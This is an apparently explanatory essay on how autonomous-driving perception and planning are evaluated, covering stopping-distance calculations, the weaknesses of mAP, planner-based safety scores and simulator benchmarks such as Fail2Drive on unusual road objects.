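An unstable label can be dangerous even if most frames are correct. A tracker estimates an object's speed from its positions over time, and some systems discard that history when the object briefly disappears or changes class. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which the car ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and the following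 car crashed in 27.3% of runs. In stop-and-go traffic, crashes were rarer, but the gap shrank to less than a metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% under normal perception. Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar problem with changing labels, and its software made this worse by imposing a delay before braking.

### How an error uses up the stopping distance

The distance a car needs to stop is

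d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 15 metres before it starts to slow and another 75 while braking, 90 metres in all.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 90 metres to stop, and a lorry has stopped 100 metres ahead. The car covers the spare 10 metres in a third of a second. If it detects the lorry one second late, the car is 70 metres away, which is 20 metres too close to stop. Braking at 6 m/s², it hits the lorry at √(2 × 6 × 20), or about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h).

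Overestimating the distance has the same effect. If perception places the lorry 15 metres too far away and the planner brakes at the last possible moment, the lorry is actually 75 metres away when the planner gives the command. The car travels 15 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 60 of the 75 metres it needs to stop, and it hits the lorry at 13.4 m/s (48 km/h). Even a shortfall of one metre means an impact at 3.5 m/s, because a car that brakes steadily loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

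Planners don't usually wait until the last moment, and many cars can brake harder than 6 m/s². Kaul and colleagues therefore rearrange the formula to give the braking that a car needs at any point:

a = (Δv)² / (2(R − Δv·t))

Here R is the distance to the object and Δv is the speed at which the car is closing on it. With the lorry 100 metres away, the car needs to brake at 5.3 m/s². A second later it needs to brake at 8.2 m/s². That is below the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the limit of emergency braking, but the car probably couldn't brake that hard on a wet road.

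Errors in speed can be worse than errors in distance, because the braking a car needs rises with the square of the closing speed. If a lorry is 90 metres ahead and the perception system wrongly estimates that it is travelling forward at 20 m/s, the planner calculates that gentle braking of 0.6 m/s² is enough, when the car actually needs 6 m/s².

An error of 15 metres in the position of a car following behind matters only if the planner is about to reverse the car or move it into a lane where someone is approaching quickly. For objects ahead, the direction of the error also matters. Placing a lorry two metres too near makes the car stop early, but placing it two metres too far away may leave the car with two metres too little room to stop.

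Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, tested how the position of a missed vehicle affects a planner used in real road tests. The planner's car was travelling at 14 m/s, and they removed a stationary vehicle from the information the planner received. Removing one behind the car did not affect their score. When the car limited its braking to 4 m/s² for comfort, it needed about 30 metres to stop, and the worst place for a missed vehicle was 30 metres ahead. Missing one at 20 or 25 metres mattered less because the car would have hit it even after detecting it.

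A car in the same test that could brake at 6 m/s² needed only about 20 metres to stop, so missing a vehicle at 25 metres would lead to a collision it could have avoided. Unavoidable collisions also vary in severity. If the car that braked more gently detected the vehicle at 20 metres, braking would reduce its impact speed from 14 m/s to about 9 m/s, which could determine whether a pedestrian in the vehicle's place survived.

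### What average precision leaves out

The standard score for an object detector, mean average precision (mAP), takes none of this into account. A detector gives each reported box a confidence value, and engineers discard the boxes below a threshold. Precision is the share of the remaining boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds, and mAP is the average of AP over the object classes.

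A common test of whether a box is correct is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the reported and real boxes share divided by the total area they cover. KITTI, an older collection of driving recordings, requires an IoU of at least 70% for cars. If a detector gets the size of a 4.5-metre car right but places it one metre off along its length, the boxes share 3.5 metres out of 5.5, or 64%, and the detection counts as wrong. The result is the same whether the box is too near or too far, and whether the car is ahead or behind.

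In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out that a detector that always reports a nonexistent object directly in front of the car gets about the same mean average precision (mAP) as one that always reports it 30 metres behind. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. But when Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene, NDS stayed roughly the same whether those vehicles were near or far, fast or slow.

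*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with nine road users from a KITTI scene, with speeds increased so that a collision would follow. The detector finds five and makes no false detections, so its precision is 100% and its recall 56%. One of the four it misses is a cyclist on a collision course. If it had found the cyclist and missed a harmless parked car, precision and recall would have been the same.

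Researchers sensibly use such scores because anyone can check whether a labelled object is really a bus. *Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay by a developer of self-driving perception software, argues that relying on such checks has limited the field to questions with unambiguous answers. A planner needs information that helps it decide how to behave, which a correct label may not provide.

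### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

Philion and colleagues proposed giving a planner the detector's output and measuring how much its plan changes. They first trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes. It takes the map and the objects from the previous two seconds, and gives a probability for each 30-centimetre square where the car might be at each quarter-second of the next four seconds. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

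PKL = Σ D(p ‖ q), with D(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities from the two runs, and the first sum is over the future time steps. If the planner gives driving on a 90% chance with the true objects but only 20% with a ghost ahead, and the rest goes to stopping, that step contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. A ghost behind the car that leaves the probabilities unchanged contributes zero.

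PKL gave a leading detector its worst score in a scene where a false detection made the truck ahead appear to be reversing, and the planner predicted that the car would stop. It gave the detector its best score in a scene where the detector reported several people who weren't there, but the car was waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues also chose cases where PKL and NDS disagreed and asked people online which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. People agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 answers. This is modest support, because some of their comments suggested that they hadn't fully understood the task.

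The score reflects any faults in the planner. A planner that has never learned to give way to cyclists will plan the same path whether or not the detector finds one, so missing a cyclist doesn't change the score. Philion's planner also has a map that reaches only 60 metres ahead. That is enough for most city streets, but the stopping distance at 30 m/s was 90 metres, and missing a lorry that far away would not affect the score.

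The difficulty of the scene can also affect the score. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) found that the detector MEGVII did worse at night than overall on mAP (0.37 against 0.53) but better on PKL (0.30 against 0.77, where lower is better). They suggest that planning may be easier at night because there are fewer road users.

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, raised the objection about the planner and offered a way around it. They replace the planner with a cost function, a formula that gives a higher value for worse situations, such as leaving the lane or getting close to another vehicle. They learn the weight of each term from human driving, then calculate how much the cost changes when another road user's position shifts slightly. This sensitivity, g, weights an ordinary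 error score:

weighted error = (1/n) Σ f(g) × error

where n is the number of road users and f is a function that gives more weight to high sensitivities. In a simulated head-on encounter, two predictions of the other vehicle's path were equally inaccurate, but one veered into the car's path and the other away from it. Their sensitivities were 0.90 and 0.21.

The cost function doesn't depend on one company's planner, but it is still a simplified model of driving, with six terms in the version for real roads. Li and Yang object to inferring an error's effect on the whole plan from only local properties of the cost. Those properties may not capture the effect of a large error, such as missing a lorry entirely rather than slightly misplacing it.

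Li and Yang accept that planner-based scores depend on the planner, but they don't think this is necessarily a drawback. They advise engineers to verify the planner first and to compare only scores from the same planner. Their braking test supports this view, since the consequences of a miss at 25 metres differ between the two cars. A planner-based score is therefore better suited to finding the dangerous errors of a particular car than to ranking detectors for cars in general.

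They also criticise PKL for treating a change of plan as a measure of harm. A falsely detected traffic cone may cause a long detour that hurts nobody, while a slight swerve in the wrong place can make the car hit a real cone. Their own score, TIP, measures how far an error shifts the planner's preference between actions. In their example, braking hard has a value of −5, while driving on has a value of 0 if the car passes a cone and −10 if it hits it. The cone is actually to one side, so driving on is better by 5. If perception places the cone two metres over, in the car's path, braking appears better by 5. This shifts the preference by 10 and gives a score of −10.

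Ten human drivers compared pairs of scenes on which TIP and PKL disagreed, and sided with TIP 61% of the time. But in this example, TIP scores a needless stop and a crash the same. If the cone is in the path but perception places it to the side, the car hits it, and the score is again −10. If hitting the cone had a value of −1,000, both errors would score −1,000.

### Scores weighted by danger

Kaul and colleagues measure ghosts and missed objects differently. For a ghost, they multiply the time it persists by the average braking it would require, which gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. For a missed object, they record the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. In one nuScenes recording, a ghost stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking required never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the car would have lost 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) in total.

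In an Argoverse 2 recording, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds, and the braking needed peaked at only 2.4 m/s². That figure may understate the danger because the recorded car slowed down with the vehicle ahead, and a car that relied on the detector might not have.

Volk and colleagues combine everything into one score from 0 to 1:

S = w_D·S_D + w_T·S_T

where S_D and S_T measure the quality of detection and tracking, and the weights w_D and w_T add up to one. For each frame, the method predicts which missed objects the car could collide with, and multiplies both parts by a factor for the worst collision. The factor is 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for a probable death. The missed cyclist therefore reduces the score to zero. Late detection lowers it as well.

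On KITTI recordings, the detector Faster-RCNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). Volk and colleagues take this as a sign that Faster-RCNN missed objects on a collision course or located them badly. They chose the score's factors by judgement and didn't test whether the score predicts crashes.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, concentrate on the side of an object that faces the car, since that is what the car would hit. Their measure EC-IoU is a version of IoU that gives each point of the real object the weight

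w = (r₀/r)^α

where r₀ is the distance from the car to the object's centre, r is the distance to the point, and α sets how strongly nearness counts. For a lorry whose centre is 10 metres away, with α = 2, a point at 8 metres has a weight of 1.56 and one at 12 metres has 0.69. The full score is the weighted area that the two boxes share, divided by the weighted area of the real box plus the plain area of the reported box outside it. A box that covers the near end of the lorry scores higher than one that covers the far end equally well.

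A related measure, USC, checks whether the reported box, seen from the car, covers the real one and is no farther away. Liao and colleagues average USC with NDS to get NDS-USC, which tolerates boxes that are too large or too near.

### Whether the scores predict collisions

A safety score is useful only if cars whose detectors do well on it crash less often. Liao and colleagues cite their earlier closed-loop simulations, which measured how strongly several scores correlated with the collision rate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, mAP reached 0.70, NDS 0.81 and NDS-USC 0.93.

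Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable result for planner-based scores in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They ran 16 lidar detectors, one at a time, in the same driving system on 36 routes in the simulator CARLA. Plain AP had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions. The two planner-based scores, which measured how far detection errors moved the planned path, had correlations of only 0.77 and 0.65. Giving more weight to nearby objects in AP produced the highest correlation, 0.955.

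Schreier and colleagues didn't test PKL or TIP, and they used only one planner. Half of their detectors were also versions saved midway through training, which may have made the differences in quality easy to detect with AP. Guo and colleagues' analysis of entries to the nuScenes detection contest suggests that the choice of score matters more among good detectors. The correlation between mAP and PKL rankings was 0.93 across all entries, but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45. AP may be good enough for rejecting a poor detector, but an engineer's choice between two strong ones can depend on the score used.

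Liao and colleagues also used their measure, EC-IoU, to train SparseDrive, an end-to-end network that both detects objects and plans a path. They added EC-IoU to the detection part of the network's loss and left the rest unchanged. The collision rate fell by about 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%, but NDS got slightly worse, falling from 52.4 to 51.5, so choosing between the two versions by NDS would have favored the one with more collisions.

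This result shows that better detection of the nearest surfaces can improve the network's planned path, but it is weak evidence about crashes on the road. The collision rates come from an open-loop test on nuScenes recordings. They differ by only about three collisions in 10,000, and the paper averages ten training runs without reporting the spread between them. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found in simulation that scores from recorded data predict closed-loop driving even less well than earlier studies had reported.

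### When to brake for a doubtful object

Even a good safety score leaves engineers to decide how certain the system must be before it brakes. If p is the probability that the object is real, braking is the better choice when

p × C(hit) > (1 − p) × C(brake)

where C(hit) is the harm of hitting it and C(brake) is the harm of braking for nothing. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake at any probability above about 0.1%.

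Lowering the threshold for braking causes many more needless stops, because shadows, steam and overhead signs vastly outnumber people in the car's path. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 people in its path and millions of harmless shapes. With a threshold of 50%, it misses 10 of the people and makes 50 needless emergency stops. Lowering the threshold to 10% reduces the misses to one but raises the needless stops to 5,000. If one stop in 500 causes an injury when a vehicle runs into the car from behind, the change spares nine people and injures about ten others. Those injuries may be less severe, which would still favour the lower threshold, but by much less than if only the missed people were counted. Needless stops also annoy drivers, and complaints about sudden braking have led to defect investigations.

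Guo and colleagues measured part of this trade-off by varying the confidence threshold for cars. The MEGVII detector's PKL was 1.35 with every box included. It improved to 0.77 at a threshold of 0.3, as false detections were removed, then worsened to 2.61 at 0.9, as real cars were removed too. All three detectors they tested did worse at 0.9 than with no threshold, so for this planner, discarding cars detected with less than 0.9 confidence disrupted the plan more than keeping every false detection.

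Engineers can also make the system wait for more evidence. Schreier and colleagues passed an object to the planner only after it had been detected in four consecutive frames. At 20 frames a second, this adds a delay of about 0.15 seconds, in which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 4.5 metres. The delay removes false detections that last only a frame or two, but not one that persists for 19 seconds.

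A car can use the waiting time to slow down gently. Slowing from 30 to 27 m/s shortens the stopping distance in the earlier example from 90 metres to about 74, at little risk to anyone behind. The harm of a needless hard stop also depends on the traffic behind the car, so a system that monitors that traffic could brake more readily when the road behind is empty.

An end-to-end network that outputs only steering and braking has no confidence threshold to adjust. Its training sets the balance between needless braking and failing to brake, and a squared-error loss penalizes both errors equally. The squared error is 36 whether the human driver braked at 6 m/s² and the network didn't brake, or the other way around. To make the car more cautious, engineers have to give failures to brake more weight in the loss, add more recordings of emergencies to the training data, or fit a separate braking system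 with an adjustable threshold.

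## Tests with unusual road objects

Researchers use two main methods to test driving networks on unusual objects. They run a network on recorded images and check whether it detects the object, or they let it drive in a simulator and check whether it avoids the object. The images come from real roads, but only a driving test shows whether a missed object leads to a crash.

### Strange pixels in street photographs

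Most of the image benchmarks use segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel a class such as road, car or building. Researchers train the network on ordinary street scenes, then test it on images containing an object outside those classes. The system computes an anomaly score for each pixel, which should be high on the strange object and low everywhere else. One simple score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability. If the network gives a sofa pixel an 84% probability of being "car", the pixel scores 0.16, while a road pixel with a 99% probability of being "road" scores 0.01. The method fails when the network's highest probability is as high for the sofa as for the road.

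For the Lost and Found benchmark, researchers placed small hazards such as boxes on real streets and filmed them from a car. Fishyscapes includes some of those images and a second set, Static, for which its developers pasted objects into ordinary street photographs. Pasting takes little work, but a network may detect traces of the editing instead of the object. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one set of pictures with unusual things anywhere in the scene and another with obstacles on the road ahead. CODA tests how well object detectors draw boxes around rare objects in real driving recordings.

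*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reproduces segmentation images whose answer key marks each region as unusual, known or ignored. A false alarm in an ignored region doesn't affect the score.

### What a false-positive rate means for one frame

A system could find every strange object by flagging the whole image, so a useful score has to count false alarms as well. The usual one is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. Researchers lower the threshold on the anomaly score until the system flags 95% of the pixels that belong to unusual objects, then calculate

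FPR95 = ordinary pixels flagged / all ordinary pixels

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a rate of 2.3% for the VL-Anomaly method on the Fishyscapes Static validation images. The paper describes this result as competitive rather than record-setting.

An image 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high has about 2.1 million pixels. If two million of them show ordinary things, a false-alarm rate of 2.3% means the system wrongly flags 46,000 pixels, enough to fill a square 214 pixels wide. If the unusual object covers 10,000 pixels and the system correctly flags 9,500 of them, only 17% of the flagged pixels belong to the object.

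The effect on a car would depend on where the 46,000 pixels are, which FPR95 does not measure. If they lie in thin lines along the edges of buildings, a simple filter could remove most of them. If they form a single patch in the car's lane, the planner receives a false detection of an object there.

A system can also reach the 95% despite a serious miss, because near objects cover far more pixels than distant ones. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box 30 centimetres wide and high covers 30 by 30 pixels at 10 metres, but only 5 by 5 at 60 metres. A system that finds all of the near box and none of the far one has detected 900 of 925 unusual pixels, or 97%. With the half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s² used earlier, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs about 43 metres to stop, so the box the system missed is the only one the car could have stopped for.

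Results are weaker on images where the objects were really on the road. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, VL-Anomaly raised the pixel-level area under the precision-recall curve from 46.0 to 69.5 out of 100. AuROC, another common measure, is the chance that a random unusual pixel scores higher than a random ordinary one, and it rose only from 93.6 to 96.0. AuROC can be close to 100 even when most alarms are false, because ordinary pixels far outnumber unusual ones.

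SegmentMeIfYouCan also scores the detection of whole objects, which is closer to what a planner needs. Mask2Anomaly, the network on which VL-Anomaly builds, reached 69.8 out of 100 for road obstacles on a measure that rewards finding objects and penalizes false detections. VL-Anomaly scored higher. But even with perfect detection, the planner would still have to distinguish unusual objects that call for hard braking, such as a concrete block, from those that don't, such as a plastic bag.

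### Rare scenes and remembered streets

Waymo's dataset *WOD-E2E* (2025) tests planning instead of detection. A network has to plan a path through each of 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in all, of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. An odd scene often has more than one good path through it, so Waymo collected human ratings of possible paths and scores the network's path against them. This is fairer than requiring the network to match what the recorded driver did, but the test is still open-loop.

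Tests on recorded drives can also reward networks for memorising places. NAVSIM, the benchmark behind the PDMS score, is widely used for end-to-end networks. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM's first version lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Networks trained on the standard split predicted road layout that no camera could see. They outperformed networks trained on a geographically separate split only where a training drive had passed the same place. On nuScenes, separating the training and test locations reduced the mapping accuracy of SparseDrive, an end-to-end network, by 59% and made its planning worse.

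Remembering a street could help a taxi that drives it every day, but the network's memory won't include a sofa that fell off a lorry that morning. A high score on familiar streets is therefore weak evidence of how the network would handle such an object.

### One hundred pairs of routes

CARLA is an open-source simulator in which networks drive through computer-generated towns. Benchmarks that use it often test networks on the same scenarios they trained on. Gerstenecker and colleagues designed Fail2Drive to test how networks handle changes to those scenarios. It has 100 pairs of routes in a virtual town covering 100 square kilometres, and the routes average 219 metres in length. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic settings. The ordinary route contains only standard CARLA situations, and the other has a single change. For example, a pedestrian may cross the road on the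 ordinary route and a pig on the changed one.

The changes fall into 17 scenario classes. Some require the car to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and others to slow down or stop for something that looks different. Some call for behaviour that is rare or absent in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. Others are irrelevant to the car, such as a construction site on the far side of the road, and it should carry on driving. Developers are allowed to pretrain their networks on internet images and text, but not to train them on Fail2Drive's own scenarios.

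The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The success rate is the percentage of runs that finish with a perfect driving score. Most of the results for individual scenarios use the harmonic mean of the two:

HM = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

On the changed routes, SimLingo had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0%, which gives an HM of 62.2.

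Gerstenecker and colleagues tested the first seven models in the table, all of them learned. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) give results in *BLUE* for five later learned models, including their own. The last row is a rule-based expert that receives exact information from the simulator.

| Model | Main input | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
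| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| AlignDrive | cameras | 75.7% | 62.7% | 17.2% |
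| BLUE | one camera | 84.0% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| BevAD | six cameras | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% |
| TFv6 | camera, lidar and radar | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | camera and lidar | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |
| Rule-based expert | true object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The seven original models had an average relative drop of 22.8%, with their average success rate falling from 63% to 48%. The expert's small drop confirms that a car can complete the changed routes, but it doesn't show that rules generalise better than learning, because the expert's developers extended its rules to handle these scenarios.

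Small differences in the table mean little. Each original model drove every route three times, for a total of 300 runs per model. If those runs were independent, chance would typically move a success rate of 60% by about 3 points up or down. CARLA also adds variation. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one scenario five times with the same settings and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The results for individual scenarios are less certain than the overall scores because each scenario class has only about six pairs.

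### Obstacles, roadworks and animals

Gerstenecker and colleagues limited their detailed analysis to the four original models that drove the ordinary routes reliably: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The models' average HM fell by 34% on the routes where they had to steer around something unfamiliar.

Completely new obstacles in the lane gave some of the worst results. TransFuser++ had an HM of 23, and the other three networks scored between 11 and 12. Many of the obstacles were large and easy to see. In one example, the obstacle stood out in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the network put no box around it and failed to avoid it. Many of the new objects came from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so Gerstenecker and colleagues doubt that unfamiliar surfaces were the main cause. The networks seem to have learned to steer around particular things, such as cones and parked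 cars, rather than anything solid in the lane.

The altered construction sites show this kind of shortcut most clearly. When the designers removed the main warning sign but left the rest of the site, TransFuser++'s HM fell from 33 to 0. SimLingo's fell less, from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 depended on the traffic cones instead, and its HM fell from 100 to 0 when the designers removed them but left the large warning sign. On a real road, someone may knock over a cone or steal a sign while the hole in the road remains.

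Cars parked at unusual angles caused smaller problems. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted bounding boxes at the usual angle instead. In some runs they still drove past the car safely, because the predicted box was close enough to the real car that the planned path cleared both.

TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to brake for deer and zebras, whose long legs resemble a person's, than for pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to put its "pedestrian" box around an animal's legs. The object detector was relying on long legs, a reasonable visual cue for people but a poor one for deciding which animals a car should avoid hitting.

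In other scenarios, road users behaved in unexpected ways. In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles take the right of way from the self-driving car at a junction. When an ordinary car did so, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 crashed noticeably more often.

### People in the lane and a wall across it

The average HM of the four models fell by 54% when the changed route required unfamiliar behaviour. In one scenario, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane, and the car has to follow slowly or overtake safely. SimLingo's HM fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit the pedestrians in 87% of cases. It often slowed down, but described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. The network had learned to follow traffic and partly applied that behaviour to people on foot, but it came too close and hit them when they paused.

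In another scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car should wait until the simulator removes the obstacle after 60 seconds. TransFuser++ lost 27% of its HM and PlanT 2.0 lost 70%. In one of TransFuser++'s failures, described earlier, it detected the blocking vehicle but planned to drive on at full speed.

The most extreme scenario puts a wall across the road. The wall shows a full-size photograph of a road in four out of five cases and a brick pattern in the other. The HM of all four models fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to fit the road in the photograph and correctly identified a car in it. In another run, it reacted to the wall but tried to avoid it by changing lanes, and crashed.

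The result for TransFuser++ is the most surprising, because it has lidar. Lidar measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it, but the network didn't act on this information. Its training data contained only obstacles that a car could drive around, so the loss had never rewarded it for stopping at a surface that covers the whole road.

HM falls from 100 to 0 in these pairs, but it is zero whenever no run succeeds, so a car that brakes and touches the wall at walking pace gets the same HM as one that hits it at full speed. Every model also failed with the brick wall, so the photographs can't explain all the failures. The ordinary route in each pair is an open road with no special scenario, so the comparison shows the combined effect of an unfamiliar wall, a deceptive picture and the need to stop and wait.

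TransFuser++'s performance dropped far less when vehicles or hay bales blocked the road, which suggests that the need to wait was only part of its difficulty. Separating the photograph's effect from the wall's would require testing the same wall with and without the picture, in enough runs to compare the two. Testers have separately tried a real painted road to see whether it can deceive a car on sale today.

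### What the networks handled well

The four models did much better when they had to slow down or stop for something with an altered appearance. Their average HM fell by only 7% in these scenarios, which included the animals and a car ahead that braked with its brake lights off.

Stickers, snow and other coverings on stop signs had no effect on three of the four networks. The fourth, SimLingo, still stopped for the signs, but its stopping violations rose from 6% to 33% of cases because it stopped farther from the line than the CARLA simulator allows. The success rate therefore counts an early stop at a junction as a failure, as it does hitting a pedestrian.

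The models were also good at ignoring irrelevant objects. Their average HM fell by about 4% across scenarios with construction sites outside their lane, crowds on the pavement, and pictures of a child or a red light on advertisements and bus stops. The exceptions were mostly overreactions. PlanT 2.0 swerved to avoid a mailbox on the centre line that it could have driven past, probably because the mailbox stood where a construction cone might. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo also drove about 10% slower on average, which could annoy passengers but would rarely hurt them.

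Bulat and colleagues tested whether changing an object, but not its position, affects whether a network drives past it. They placed 14 different objects at the roadside, one at a time, each extending half a metre into the lane and leaving about 8 metres free. TFv6 passed 12 of them in every run, but failed to pass a vending machine and a plastic chair in two out of three runs each. SimLingo, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD passed all 14 every time. Four failures in 42 runs are too few to tell why TFv6 stopped. Stopping for a plastic chair is safer than failing to detect it, provided that the car behind has room to stop.

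### Failing with the right positions

PlanT 2.0 receives object positions directly from the simulator, so it can't miss an object because of a perception error. Even so, its success rate fell from 85% to 58%, the largest relative drop of the seven original models. It often failed to stop for vehicles blocking the road, even though it had received their positions. Its collapse at the construction sites without cones also can't be due to a camera misidentifying a sign.

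Better object detection alone would therefore not solve the problem. In a modular pipeline, the planner could have perfect data and still apply a habit that only works in familiar scenes. In an end-to-end network, perception and planning failures may occur together, and you can't tell from a crash how much each contributed. Subtracting PlanT's failures from TransFuser++'s wouldn't give the share due to perception, because the two networks learned different habits.

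Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (*Dash2Sim*, 2026) found similar planning failures in scenes from real roads. They reconstructed American roadworks from dashcam videos and tested planners on 2,201 of the scenes, giving the planners a map and the positions of the objects. To exclude faulty reconstructions, they kept only scenes where replaying the human driver's route scored above 90 out of 100.

With other traffic following its recorded paths, three learned planners scored 18, 24 and 33, a rule-based planner scored 53, and a hybrid of learning and rules scored 57.5. One of the learned planners collided in 52% of scenes, while another collided in only 4% but made little progress.

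The learned planners had all trained on ordinary driving, so the result partly reflects a lack of roadworks in their training data. Even the rule-based and hybrid planners struggled with the lane changes that temporary lanes require. A planner that follows the mapped centre of the lane has to break that rule to follow cones across a double yellow line, which human drivers do without much thought.

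Rule-based driving can fail at simpler tasks too. Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine 49 to 68 centimetres into the lane, always leaving enough room to pass. CARLA's rule-based expert, which receives exact information from the simulator, touched the machine in all 36 runs. So did TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which had trained on the expert's driving. A network that perfectly imitates an expert also copies the expert's mistakes, and the training loss does not penalize them.

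### Newer models and a misleading score

The best of the original seven models succeeded on 61.1% of changed routes, and BridgeDrive later reached 75.0%. BevAD reached 68.7% with cameras alone, higher than the original TransFuser++ with lidar. But the later models also improved on ordinary routes, so the gap between the two kinds of route didn't shrink much. BridgeDrive's success rate was 20 percentage points lower on changed routes than on ordinary ones, compared with 17 points lower for TransFuser++.

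Some researchers have improved existing models instead:

- *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes further training on situations that come up when the network itself is driving. Its success rate on changed routes was about 11 points higher than SimLingo's. It also stopped at blocked roads where SimLingo often crashed, although its training had never included that scenario.
- Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues (2026), in *Expand-and-Prune*, gave BridgeDrive a wider choice of candidate paths while it drove, without retraining it. They report that the gains were largest on the changed routes.
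- Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, added a layer of driving skills and rules around existing models, and raised BridgeDrive's success on changed routes from 75.0% to 94.0%.

The last figure nearly matches the expert's, but it doesn't measure performance on unseen scenes, because Huang and colleagues had used records from Fail2Drive to revise the skills and rules. They didn't change the network's weights. The result shows that engineers can fix many of these failures once they know about them, but not that the system can handle a strange object on first sight. Researchers have also used Fail2Drive to test a separate safeguard.

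The driving score can also reward dangerous behaviour. In a test by Bulat and colleagues, two parked cars narrow the road until there is no room to pass. At the widths they classed as blocked, TransFuser++, TFv6 and the expert always stopped, and their average driving scores were between 37.8 and 40.6. SimLingo always hit the parked cars but scored 52.2, because completing more of the route outweighed the collision penalty. BridgeDrive never stopped either, and pushed a parked car by up to 55 metres, but it scored 36.1, so the driving score doesn't always favour reckless driving.

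Their alternative, decision accuracy, gives equal weight to two abilities:

DA = ½ × (share of open gaps passed cleanly + share of closed gaps where the car stops)

A car that always stops scores 0.5. Averaged over the narrowing road and two tests of turning across oncoming traffic, TFv6 scored 0.60, SimLingo 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26. BridgeDrive thus came last among the driving models in a test of when to stop, although it has the highest Fail2Drive success rate in the table. The two results are compatible because most of Fail2Drive's routes don't require a long wait. But an engineer who chose BridgeDrive for its benchmark score would get a car that can't reliably detect when a gap is too small.

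The labels "open" and "closed" depend partly on the safety margins that Bulat and colleagues chose. When they varied those margins, the middle of the ranking changed, but SimLingo and BridgeDrive stayed at the bottom.

Fail2Drive's success rate avoids the worst of this problem, since any collision makes a run unsuccessful. Its own weakness is that a run also fails if the car stops safely at a blocked road and never sets off again.

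### From the simulator to the road

None of these results measures the chance that a real car will hit an unusual object. Fail2Drive tests changes chosen to expose failures. A car might meet a cow every few years and never meet a wall with a road printed on it, but the benchmark's average weights each scenario by its number of routes, not by how often drivers encounter it.

Networks trained in the simulator may also learn habits they wouldn't learn in real traffic. In recent versions of CARLA, pedestrians appear only when they matter to a scenario, so a network can learn to react to every pedestrian. A network trained in a real city sees thousands of people who stay on the pavement. CARLA also has few distinct objects, so a network can more easily memorise particular cones and signs. The 22.8% drop therefore can't be applied to Tesla's or Waymo's networks, which learned from far more varied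 recordings and weren't tested.

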